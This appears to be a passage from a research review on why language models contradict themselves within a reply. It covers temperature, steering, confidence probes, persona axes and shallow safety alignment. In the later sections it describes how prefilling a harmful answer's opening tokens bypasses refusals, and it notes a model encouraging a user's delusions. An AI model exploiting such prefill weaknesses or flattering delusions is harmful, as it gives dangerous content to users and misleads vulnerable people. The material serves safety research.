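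In 215 of 522 traces on exam questions, the probe was at least 90 percent confident in one answer throughout. These traces had 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, or about one in 50, compared with 0.045, or about one in 22, in the other traces. Written changes of direction are therefore more common when the model's answer is unsettled. But they also appear when it is settled, so the claim in the paper's summary that they appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts is stronger than these numbers support.

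In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90 percent on the same answer. In another, the model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3 and first leaned towards the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it considered how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

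Shifts in the probe and written reconsiderations did not occur in a consistent order. On the easier exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as at other times. On graduate-level science questions, this pattern disappeared. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written change tended to come before the shift, and changing the size of the window altered the results. A flip in the forced answer is therefore not a reliable sign that a written reversal is about to occur or has just occurred.

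### How temperature changes the odds

If one unlikely forking token can send a reply the wrong way, a lower temperature should prevent some reversals by making such tokens rarer. It would not help where the token that leads to the reversal is the most likely one.

The model gives each possible token *i* a score z_i. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

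where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the differences between scores, and dividing by a large one shrinks them. As *T* approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100 percent.

If a reply can open only with "Yes" or "No", and their scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring opening has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/*T*)), where *T* is the sampling temperature. That is 12 percent at *T* = 0.5, 27 percent at *T* = 1 and 38 percent at *T* = 2.

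Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts wrong openings from 27 to 12 percent if the favoured opening is correct, but raises them from 73 to 88 percent if it is wrong.

The effect on reversals follows if the model recovers equally often at every temperature. With the 80 percent recovery rate from the earlier worked example, and counting retractions and unmarked contradictions together, the results are:

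| Temperature | Wrong openings, right one favoured | Reversals | Wrong openings, wrong one favoured | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 88% | 70% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 62% | 50% |

A low temperature therefore removes reversals that begin with an unlucky token, but makes reversals that begin with a likely error more common. In the physics reply, for example, the wrong "9" was the most likely digit, so GPT-3.5 would write it every time at a temperature of zero.

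The temperature applies to every token, so it can also change how often a model recovers. In the snowballing experiment, a higher temperature barely helped GPT-4, which gave wrong openings a high probability. GPT-2 also fell into repetition without randomness, which shows that a reply can change course without it.

### Looping at low temperature

A reasoning model that always picks the most probable next token (temperature 0) can get stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 replies per problem at each temperature. They counted a reply as looping if one long passage appeared at least 20 times.

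Every reasoning model looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its replies, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate. The smaller model also looped more on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).

Most loops repeat a statement without contradicting it, so they are not reversals. In one exception, OpenThinker3-1.5B was asked to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake with the divisibility rule for 11, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times. Each restart withdrew the previous attempt, but the most likely next step was still the wrong one.

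To find out why this happens, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on walks through a diagram. Each walk led from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. At every step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The models could not learn which branch was right, so they should divide the 0.7 among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, then becomes the most likely move, although the five branches together are more likely. At temperature zero, the trained models often went back and forth between the start and the junction.

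The same could happen in a written reply. "Wait, let me reconsider" is a stock phrase, while a useful next step might take any of a dozen forms, each with a small probability. A low temperature would then favour the stock phrase even if the model would usually have taken one of the useful steps.

In a second experiment relevant to self-conditioning, the training walks took each of the five branches equally often. At temperature zero, however, the models kept returning to the same one or two branches, and only 44 percent of walks reached the goal, compared with about 99 percent at higher temperatures. The models may have been copying their own earlier choices to some extent, but some of the repetition must come from what they had learned, because their second-ranked branch, which the software never picked at temperature zero, also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60 percent of the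 time.

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. In one version of the first experiment, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. The extra randomness let the models escape loops but did not teach them the right branch.

### What has been measured at different temperatures

No study here isolates the effect of temperature on reversals within one reply. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, come closest. They collected more than a million reasoning traces, most of them from a small Qwen2.5 model during training, at temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. GPT-4o judged whether each trace switched strategies partway through.

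About 6.3 percent of traces contained such a shift. The table gives the rates for the small Qwen model. The middle column can be calculated from the published totals for all four temperatures.

| Task | Traces with a shift, average of 0, 0.05 and 0.3 | Traces with a shift at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| Cryptic crossword clues | 0.8% | 2.4% |

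At the highest temperature, shifts became less common on two tasks and three times as common on the third. If randomness were the main cause of shifts, they should have become more common on all three tasks, so these results count against that explanation.

On the maths problems, the model was also right less often in traces with a shift (14 percent) than in those without (33 percent). A gap of about 8 percentage points remained when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, so problem difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

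These shifts are not quite reversals, since a trace can drop algebra and try a diagram without withdrawing an answer. The detection also relied on cues such as "wait" and "actually", so it would miss most unmarked contradictions. The absolute rates are uncertain too. A test of DeepSeek-R1 at five temperatures found shifts in at most 0.25 percent of its traces, while a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 4.96 percent for the same model on maths.

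In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied opinions, which the maths and puzzle experiments leave out. They gave models from five families moral dilemmas and social questions, and asked for ten arguments, starting with those based on the values the model preferred. They sampled ten long replies at temperature 0.9, ranked the values by how early each one appeared, and compared the rankings between replies.

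The rankings agreed more closely in post-trained models. They also agreed more closely on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, than on broad issues such as crime and technology. On the broad issues, the values a model puts first depend more on which reply the software samples. But Nair and Wang used only one temperature for this comparison, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to temperature. They also compared separate replies, each of which may have been consistent throughout.

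A direct test would ask one model the same questions at several temperatures and count the replies that state a position and then contradict it. Researchers could then repeat the count with a prefilled opening, varying the temperature only for the rest of the reply. Prefilling would remove temperature's effect on which opening the model writes, leaving only its effect on whether the model later contradicts that opening.

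## Experiments that read or change the model's internal state

Changing or regenerating a reply's text shows what leads to a reversal, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers can record an open-weight model's internal state and alter it while the model writes. A recording may show that some pattern comes before a retraction, and altering the pattern tests whether the retraction depends on it.

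### Steering and features

In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal state. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the state itself, and the change at one layer is

h → h + b·d

where *h* is the state, *d* is the direction and *b* is the strength. Researchers usually repeat the addition at every token. If *d* corresponds to cooking, a strong enough push makes the model write about cooking whatever the question was.

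Researchers can find a direction by subtracting one average state from another, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No", or by using a sparse autoencoder, as Anthropic did to look for emotion-related features. The autoencoder's encoder turns the state into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero for any one token. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature and rebuilds the state by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Researchers can boost a feature by adding its direction to the state, or remove it by subtracting its current contribution.

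### Recovery under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used steering to cause errors and tested whether the model would recover while the steering continued. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while boosting a feature unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the model openly started again.

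The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability in the same reply. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which concerns the bending of light, because the feature was still being boosted.

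With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 replies. Its last attempt was better than its first in about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all replies. The other four models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2 percent of replies and improved in under 1 percent. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart.

These restarts are retractions, because the model openly withdraws its first attempt at an answer. They differ slightly from a "no" that becomes a "yes", though, because the withdrawn text is often irrelevant rather than false.

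The result does not depend on the autoencoder. When McKenzie and colleagues instead steered with directions taken from the model's internal state on random Wikipedia article titles, 3.6 percent of 278 replies restarted and improved. Steering strength matters because weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the large model about 41 percent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 percent for the others. They chose that layer after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can counteract it. The models also differ in design and training.

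### What triggers a restart

A model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its internal state, or because it reads the irrelevant text it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled a new reply with the off-topic opening of a steered one and let Llama-3.3-70B continue with the steering off.

| What the model continued from | Replies | Openly restarted | Restarts that improved the reply |
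|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, 500 characters, no steering | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Off-topic opening, 1,100 characters, no steering | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Off-topic opening, 1,500 characters, no steering | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Off-topic opening, 2,000 characters, no steering | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Nothing planted, steering throughout | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

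The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, so reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and the new attempts worse. (The steered rate is lower than 7.4 percent because this comparison needed long off-topic passages, which ruled out questions where the model had corrected itself early.)

In most of the experiments with planted answers, earlier text led the model to write more of the same. Here it occasionally led the model to abandon what it had written, but more than 86 percent of the unsteered continuations contained no open restart. Some of these may have returned to the question without saying so, which this count would miss.

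After a steered model restarts its answer, its new on-topic sentences might be enough to keep it on topic, since models tend to continue text in a similar way. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries, scoring only the continuation. With steering on and no added text, the model scored 8.7. When they first gave it an on-topic passage written without steering, the same length as the model's own corrected text, it scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Ordinary on-topic text therefore accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or a little under half.

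McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may be unusually good context, or that correcting an error triggers some further process inside the model. Selection could also explain part of the difference. They define steering resistance as a restart that improved the reply. If all 447 cases meet this definition, the model's own text comes only from successful recoveries, while the continuations from planted passages also include failures.

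### More restarts, but no better ones

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in restarting by pairing questions with their own replies and then with replies to other questions. They selected 26 features that responded differently to the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero cut restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce either rate.

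The effect is causal but modest, since about three quarters of the restarts remained. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because successful recoveries fell only from about 12 to 9 out of roughly 240 replies per condition.

About half of the 26 features were more active on mismatched replies, while the rest showed little difference or the opposite pattern. Removing either group reduced restarts, so the features are not simply a detector of off-topic text. As a set, they were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages that the model later corrected as in replies that needed no correction. This is weak evidence that the features signal an error, because the irrelevant text could itself have raised their activity.

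The effect was much larger when the prompt included an extra sentence telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. The model then restarted in 31.7 percent of replies, but only about half of the restarts improved the reply, as before.

Training had the same effect on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples that began off topic, admitted it and then answered properly. One example about adding fractions began with Roman aqueducts. McKenzie and colleagues trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would learn to recover without also learning to go off topic. As they raised the share of these examples from 10 to 90 percent, the model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

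By contrast, training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a wrong draft raised its accuracy. In that experiment the error was only in the text, whereas steering keeps pushing the model off topic after it restarts. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have given better results. Answer thrashing may involve a similar lasting push, because the model still has the memorised answer after each correction.

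### Confidence and backtracking

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning models reconsider without an obvious cause such as steering. They collected 9,424 traces from three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. They marked every "answer proposal", a sentence that gives an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop.

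When the models reconsidered an answer in these traces, they mostly kept it. In 84 to 89 percent of traces, depending on the model, the model proposed only one answer but repeated it, proposing it about five to nine times in total. In the other 11 to 16 percent, it proposed at least two different answers. Guesses and passing mentions did not count as proposed answers, so the 11 to 16 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often these models reverse a stated answer within a trace.

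Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues measured the model's confidence in two ways. In one, they added the start of a sentence rating confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. A 60 percent probability of "8" and a 40 percent probability of "5", for example, would give a rating of 6.8. These ratings only weakly predicted whether the model would stop at that answer, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The highest possible correlation was about 0.59, because far more proposals led to further reasoning than to stopping.

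For the second measure of confidence, the researchers separately averaged the model's internal states behind 100 high confidence ratings and 100 low ones, then subtracted the low average from the high. The difference is a "confidence direction", and a state's position along it gives a measure of confidence without the model having to rate itself.

In two of the models, this internal measure predicted stopping better than the rating did. On a test set of proposals, the correlation for Olmo 3 was 0.49 with the internal measure and 0.33 with the rating. For Qwen3, it was 0.64 and 0.26. The difference was greatest in traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the ratings barely predicted stopping. The third model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and its internal measure did not predict stopping at all. In all three models, though, the next word was more likely to be one such as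 "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" when internal confidence was lower.

The internal measure comes from the last token of a proposal, so low confidence precedes the backtracking word. But these correlations compare one proposal with another and don't track confidence from sentence to sentence, so they don't show whether confidence drops shortly before the model reconsiders or was low all along.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues then steered the model along the confidence direction at that one token. The table shows the average change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points.

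| Model | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 | −22 |
| Qwen3 32B | +42 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 | −34 |

Half of the proposals in this test were final proposals, which already rarely led to a backtracking word, so the probability of such a word had more room to rise than to fall.

After the model proposed an answer partway through a trace, steering its confidence on every later token changed how long it kept reasoning. Raising confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer proposed answers. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposed answers. Accuracy changed little either way. On one competition problem, Olmo 3 proposed the correct answer, 107, but the trace then included doubts about it because an Olympiad problem might have a smaller answer. With its confidence raised,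 the model kept 107 and stopped.

Raising confidence from the first token was riskier. It shortened traces by 8 to 20 percent, but Olmo 3's score on AIME problems fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, a loss of about six attempts out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering raised the score to 79.2 percent, which suggests that some of the early uncertainty was useful.

The confidence direction does more than change how likely the model is to write "wait". Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It also changed the probability of backtracking but had much less effect on the confidence ratings. In Olmo 3, the logit lens linked the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", and the second direction to words such as "However".

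The researchers also tried adding a sentence that expressed confidence in the answer, and the models ended their reasoning soon afterwards more often than under single-token steering. A neutral sentence produced about 40 to 70 percent of that increase, so the wording mattered, but much of the effect came from adding any sentence at all.

These results show that confidence can control whether a model reconsiders, but its influence may be weaker in normal use than under steering. Models sometimes stop while still unsure, remarking on how long they have spent. Reconsidering also takes several forms. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features in a small reasoning model that make "wait" more or less likely. Altering such features led the model to start over, recall facts, express uncertainty or double-check, and only some of these behaviors are likely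 to change an answer.

### The Assistant Axis

A shift of persona would be broader than low confidence in one answer. The model would begin a reply as one character and continue as another that has different opinions or is more willing to help. Testing for this requires a way to measure persona inside the model.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction in the internal states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that runs from role-play to ordinary assistant replies. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each of 275 roles. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal state over the replies in which it actually played that role, and they took a separate average over its ordinary replies as an assistant. The axis is the ordinary average minus the mean of the role averages. Consultants and reviewers lie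 near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other.

Moving a model along the axis changes the character it presents. When Qwen3 was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

To see when models move along the axis without steering, Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with another language model as the user. Help with coding or writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since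 the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

If drift depends on the user's message, it is unlikely to be a common cause of reversals, because that message stays the same throughout a reply. The best-known reversals also fit the theory poorly. They followed questions about a date or an emoji, which are more like the bounded, practical requests that kept models near the assistant end than the emotional disclosures that moved them away.

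Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement, which they call activation capping. At selected layers, they changed the state by the rule

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and *τ* is the lowest position they allow. A state already at or above *τ* stays as it is. If *τ* is 5 and the state's position is 3, the rule adds 2*v* and brings it up to 5.

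On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It also helped in long conversations. Qwen3 encouraged a user's delusions about AI, telling them "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but gave more measured replies to the same messages when capping was applied. Lu and colleagues did not count self-contradictions, so it isn't known whether capping makes a single reply more consistent.

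### Looking for a persona shift within one reply

Lu and colleagues averaged the model's position on the axis over all the tokens in a turn, which hides any movement within the turn. A reply that fell steadily from 10 to 0 would have the same average as one that stayed at 5.

Sun, Lu and colleagues studied much shorter texts in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B one question, about a dead sourdough starter, and limited its replies to 50 tokens. The model played either a terse emergency nurse or an anxious, apologetic programming student.

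Their method alters what attention stores. For each token, every attention layer saves a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They argue that far more than the written transcript connects one step to the next.

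When Sun and colleagues replaced the nurse's stored keys and values with the student's in the middle layers, the nurse's reply took on the student's "um" and apologies. Replacing them in the early layers made the stored values there match the student's about as closely, but none of the student's expressions appeared in the reply. A persona can therefore be detectable in an internal measurement without affecting what the model writes.

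The transplanted values came from the student's reply, which was worded differently from the nurse's, so the wording might have caused the change. In a control, both versions of the model processed the same reply and differed only in the system prompt. Transplanting the values still moved the nurse's internal state towards the student's. The internal state therefore depends on the persona set by the prompt, not only on the words of the reply.

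In another test, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's internal state towards the student's at a single late layer, and the model's next step moved it back by about the same amount. If other layers respond the same way, a brief disturbance to the persona would fade before it could redirect a reply.

The study was small, with one pair of personas and ten replies per condition, and the researchers imposed every change of persona themselves. Neither they nor Lu and colleagues tracked a persona through a reply that reversed its position, so neither study measured whether the persona changes before the position does, which is the most important thing to measure here.

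### An underspecified character, or just the text

The case for persona instability rests more on theory. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) describes the assistant as a character that nobody has fully defined. As Ko and Geiping (2026) summarise the argument in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, post-training leaves gaps in the character, and the model fills them with patterns from its training text, which describes assistants that behave in very different ways. A model that has learned two incompatible patterns for what the assistant would say might then write a little of each.

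*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to a reversal. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its reasoning trace that it is. But its visible answer first called the sum incorrect, then called it correct and apologised for the confusion. The simple form of early commitment cannot explain this, because the model had already worked out the answer in the trace.

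Marks and colleagues see a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model predicts that the assistant will say "No", perhaps because the questions look like tricks, but also predicts that it will be knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor given contradictory stage directions. They admit that people seldom reverse themselves on simple facts, so a reply that does so fits poorly with a theory in which models imitate human-like characters.

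A simpler explanation is that the text already in the reply leads the model to correct itself. The model tends to open with "No" on these questions. Once the reply contains the claim that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect, the error is obvious and a correction becomes the likely continuation. This explanation assumes the same bias towards "No" but no conflict between characters.

Explaining a reversal by a change in persona is closer than it looks to explaining it by the content of the text. A model computes its stored keys and values from the preceding text, and the same text produces the same state, apart from small numerical differences. Unless an experimenter alters that state, the persona cannot change while the text stays the same. A persona is at most a description of how the model responds to the text, and it is useful only if it predicts something that the content of the text does not.

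The prefilling control favours the simpler account, at least for restarts, because reading off-topic text was enough to trigger them. Persona may still influence how firmly a model keeps to what it has written. In Armstrong's experiment, for example, a planted "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely in far more cases when one model's prompt described it as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

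Llama-3.3-70B would be convenient for a direct test because McKenzie and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used it. Researchers could record where its activations fall on the Assistant Axis at every token of replies that reverse, then regenerate those replies with capping on. If the activations move along the axis before each reversal and capping makes reversals rarer, persona is part of the cause. If capping leaves reversals just as common, movement along this axis does not produce them.

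## Refusals that turn into compliance, and the reverse

A refusal is a stated position, and reversing it matters more than correcting a date. When Claude changed its answer about 2027, the reader ended up with the right year. If a reply refuses to give dangerous instructions and then gives them, the reader has the instructions despite the refusal. Switching from compliance to refusal has a similar problem, because chatbots usually show text as they write it, so the reader can already have seen whatever came before the refusal.

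Replies that start to comply and then refuse seem to be rare when nobody interferes. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven open-weight models and found 31 (0.36 percent) that opened as if complying. Most of these were not really reversals, because they offered general help, such as with creative writing, and then declined the specific request, such as for fake reviews. Only two gave part of what the user wanted before declining. The count covers only replies that a panel of classifiers had judged to be refusals, so it doesn't measure how often a refusal gives way to compliance.

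### Safety training and the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the chat and base versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma. The chat models' refusals were very uniform. Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

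To find out where training had made a difference, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and had both versions read them token by token. At each position, they compared the two versions' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_w p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives token *w* and q(w) is the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them 90 and 10 percent and the base model gives them 10 and 90, D is 1.76. If the chat model gives 60 and 40 and the base model 50 and 50, D is only 0.02. In the experiment, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

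Opening with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but only to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent when its reply already began with a refusal phrase. Refusals in ordinary text tend to continue, and the base model had learned that pattern. Self-conditioning therefore makes a model unlikely to refuse and then spontaneously comply.

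The same influence makes a model less safe when its reply begins like a harmful answer. The chat version of Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful answer to a plain request. But when Qi and colleagues started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases.

Attackers exploit this weakness by placing text in the reply or by writing input that makes a compliant opening more likely. In most such cases the model never states a refusal, so it has no position to reverse. Hostile input is therefore a well-supported cause of harmful replies but a weaker explanation for reversals. Once the model has begun to comply, it would have to reverse itself to make the reply safe, and a shallowly trained model often fails to do so.

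A refusal depends on more than its opening words, though. Howard and colleagues used a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict almost perfectly whether it would refuse. They also raised the temperature from 1 to 2, which made models less likely to use their usual openings. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused at temperature zero, the share of replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5 to 47.3 percent, but the model mostly declined in other ways, and the share that complied rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent.

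Across all seven models, 91.9 percent of refusals remained refusals at temperature 2. Repeated attempts make at least one compliant reply more likely. For between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the requests that a model would otherwise refuse, depending on the model and question set, at least one of ten replies complied. These results compare separate replies, so they show that randomness can change whether a model refuses, but not that it makes a model abandon a refusal partway through a reply.

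*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Why the later words of a refusal teach so little

Developers train models on whole refusals, yet the effect is concentrated at the start. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how predictable a refusal becomes once it has begun.

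During training, a model learns more from tokens it predicted badly. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. If a base model gives "I" a 5 percent chance of opening its reply to a harmful request, the push is 0.95. If it gives a word near the end of the refusal a 99 percent chance, the push is only 0.01. The base model can already continue a refusal, so it mostly has to learn how to start one.

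Lyu and colleagues put this in a theorem. They assume that after some point in the reply, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. A small change to the model's parameters can then alter its predictions at a rate of at most

C√(2ε)

where *C* is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the token scores. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.14*C*, and it approaches zero as the text becomes fully predictable.

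Real refusals are less predictable than the theorem assumes. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe typical values of only around 50 percent. At that probability, the formula gives a limit of *C*, but the rate can never exceed half of *C* anyway, so the limit is useful only when the probability is above 87.5 percent. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. The argument explains why early words should receive more of the training, but it does not prove that later words receive almost none.

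Another cause, according to Qi and colleagues, is that ordinary training contains hardly any replies that begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise. The model therefore gets little training in stopping a harmful reply once it has begun.

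### Training on replies that recover

Qi and colleagues supplied that practice with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The switch is abrupt, sometimes in the middle of the instructions, to teach the model to refuse from any position. They used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came first, as usual, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep it as helpful as before.

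The table shows how often Llama 2 produced harmful content after part of a harmful answer had been planted.

| Tokens planted | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model did slightly worse on a general test of helpfulness, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

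However, this protection weakens as a harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 that had been through this kind of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused in only 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the question set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. The protection was also fragile. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer fell from 90 to 10 percent.

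Changing the order of the training examples can also affect later tokens in a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They began with pairs where the model's answer was already closer to the safe reply, and moved on to harder pairs in three stages. The models' earlier safety training had been removed, so any refusals had to come from the new training.

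They measured how much less likely the training made each token of an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = ln p_before(t) − ln p_after(t)

Here *t* is the token's position, and the two probabilities are the model's for that token before and after training. At positions 20 to 100, the average δ was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard training thus made a typical token 27 times less likely, and the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely. So standard training affected tokens well beyond the opening in this case, perhaps because it explicitly penalises the unsafe reply.

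Across three sets of unfamiliar requests, the staged training lowered the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. When the reply already contained part of a harmful answer, the rate fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6 to 29.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. Making harmful tokens less likely evidently does not guarantee that the model will switch to refusing. The models refused almost no harmless requests, and their scores on two general tests changed by at most about 3 percentage points.

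*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it replies. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the word that states the decision. Overwriting that word made replies safer or less safe, depending on the change. The reply therefore still depends heavily on an early commitment, although the model writes something about the request before making it.

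### Where a reasoning model decides

A reasoning model can decide whether to refuse in its trace, before it answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four such models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They had each model write five traces per request and five answers from each trace, then scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers that shared only a request. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a trace averaged 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

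To find where a model decides to refuse or comply, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut its reasoning traces after each sentence and generated ten continuations from each cut. For each model, they used 32 requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled gradually over the trace. This difference may arise because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules before answering, whereas no safety training is documented for the Llama model.

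The first sentence could affect whether the model complied even when it didn't state a decision. For one request about a crime, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the first sentence noted that somebody was asking for such help. Another first sentence with nearly the same meaning led to an average compliance score of 0.98. The effect was similar in a second model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have picked up the association from DeepSeek-R1.

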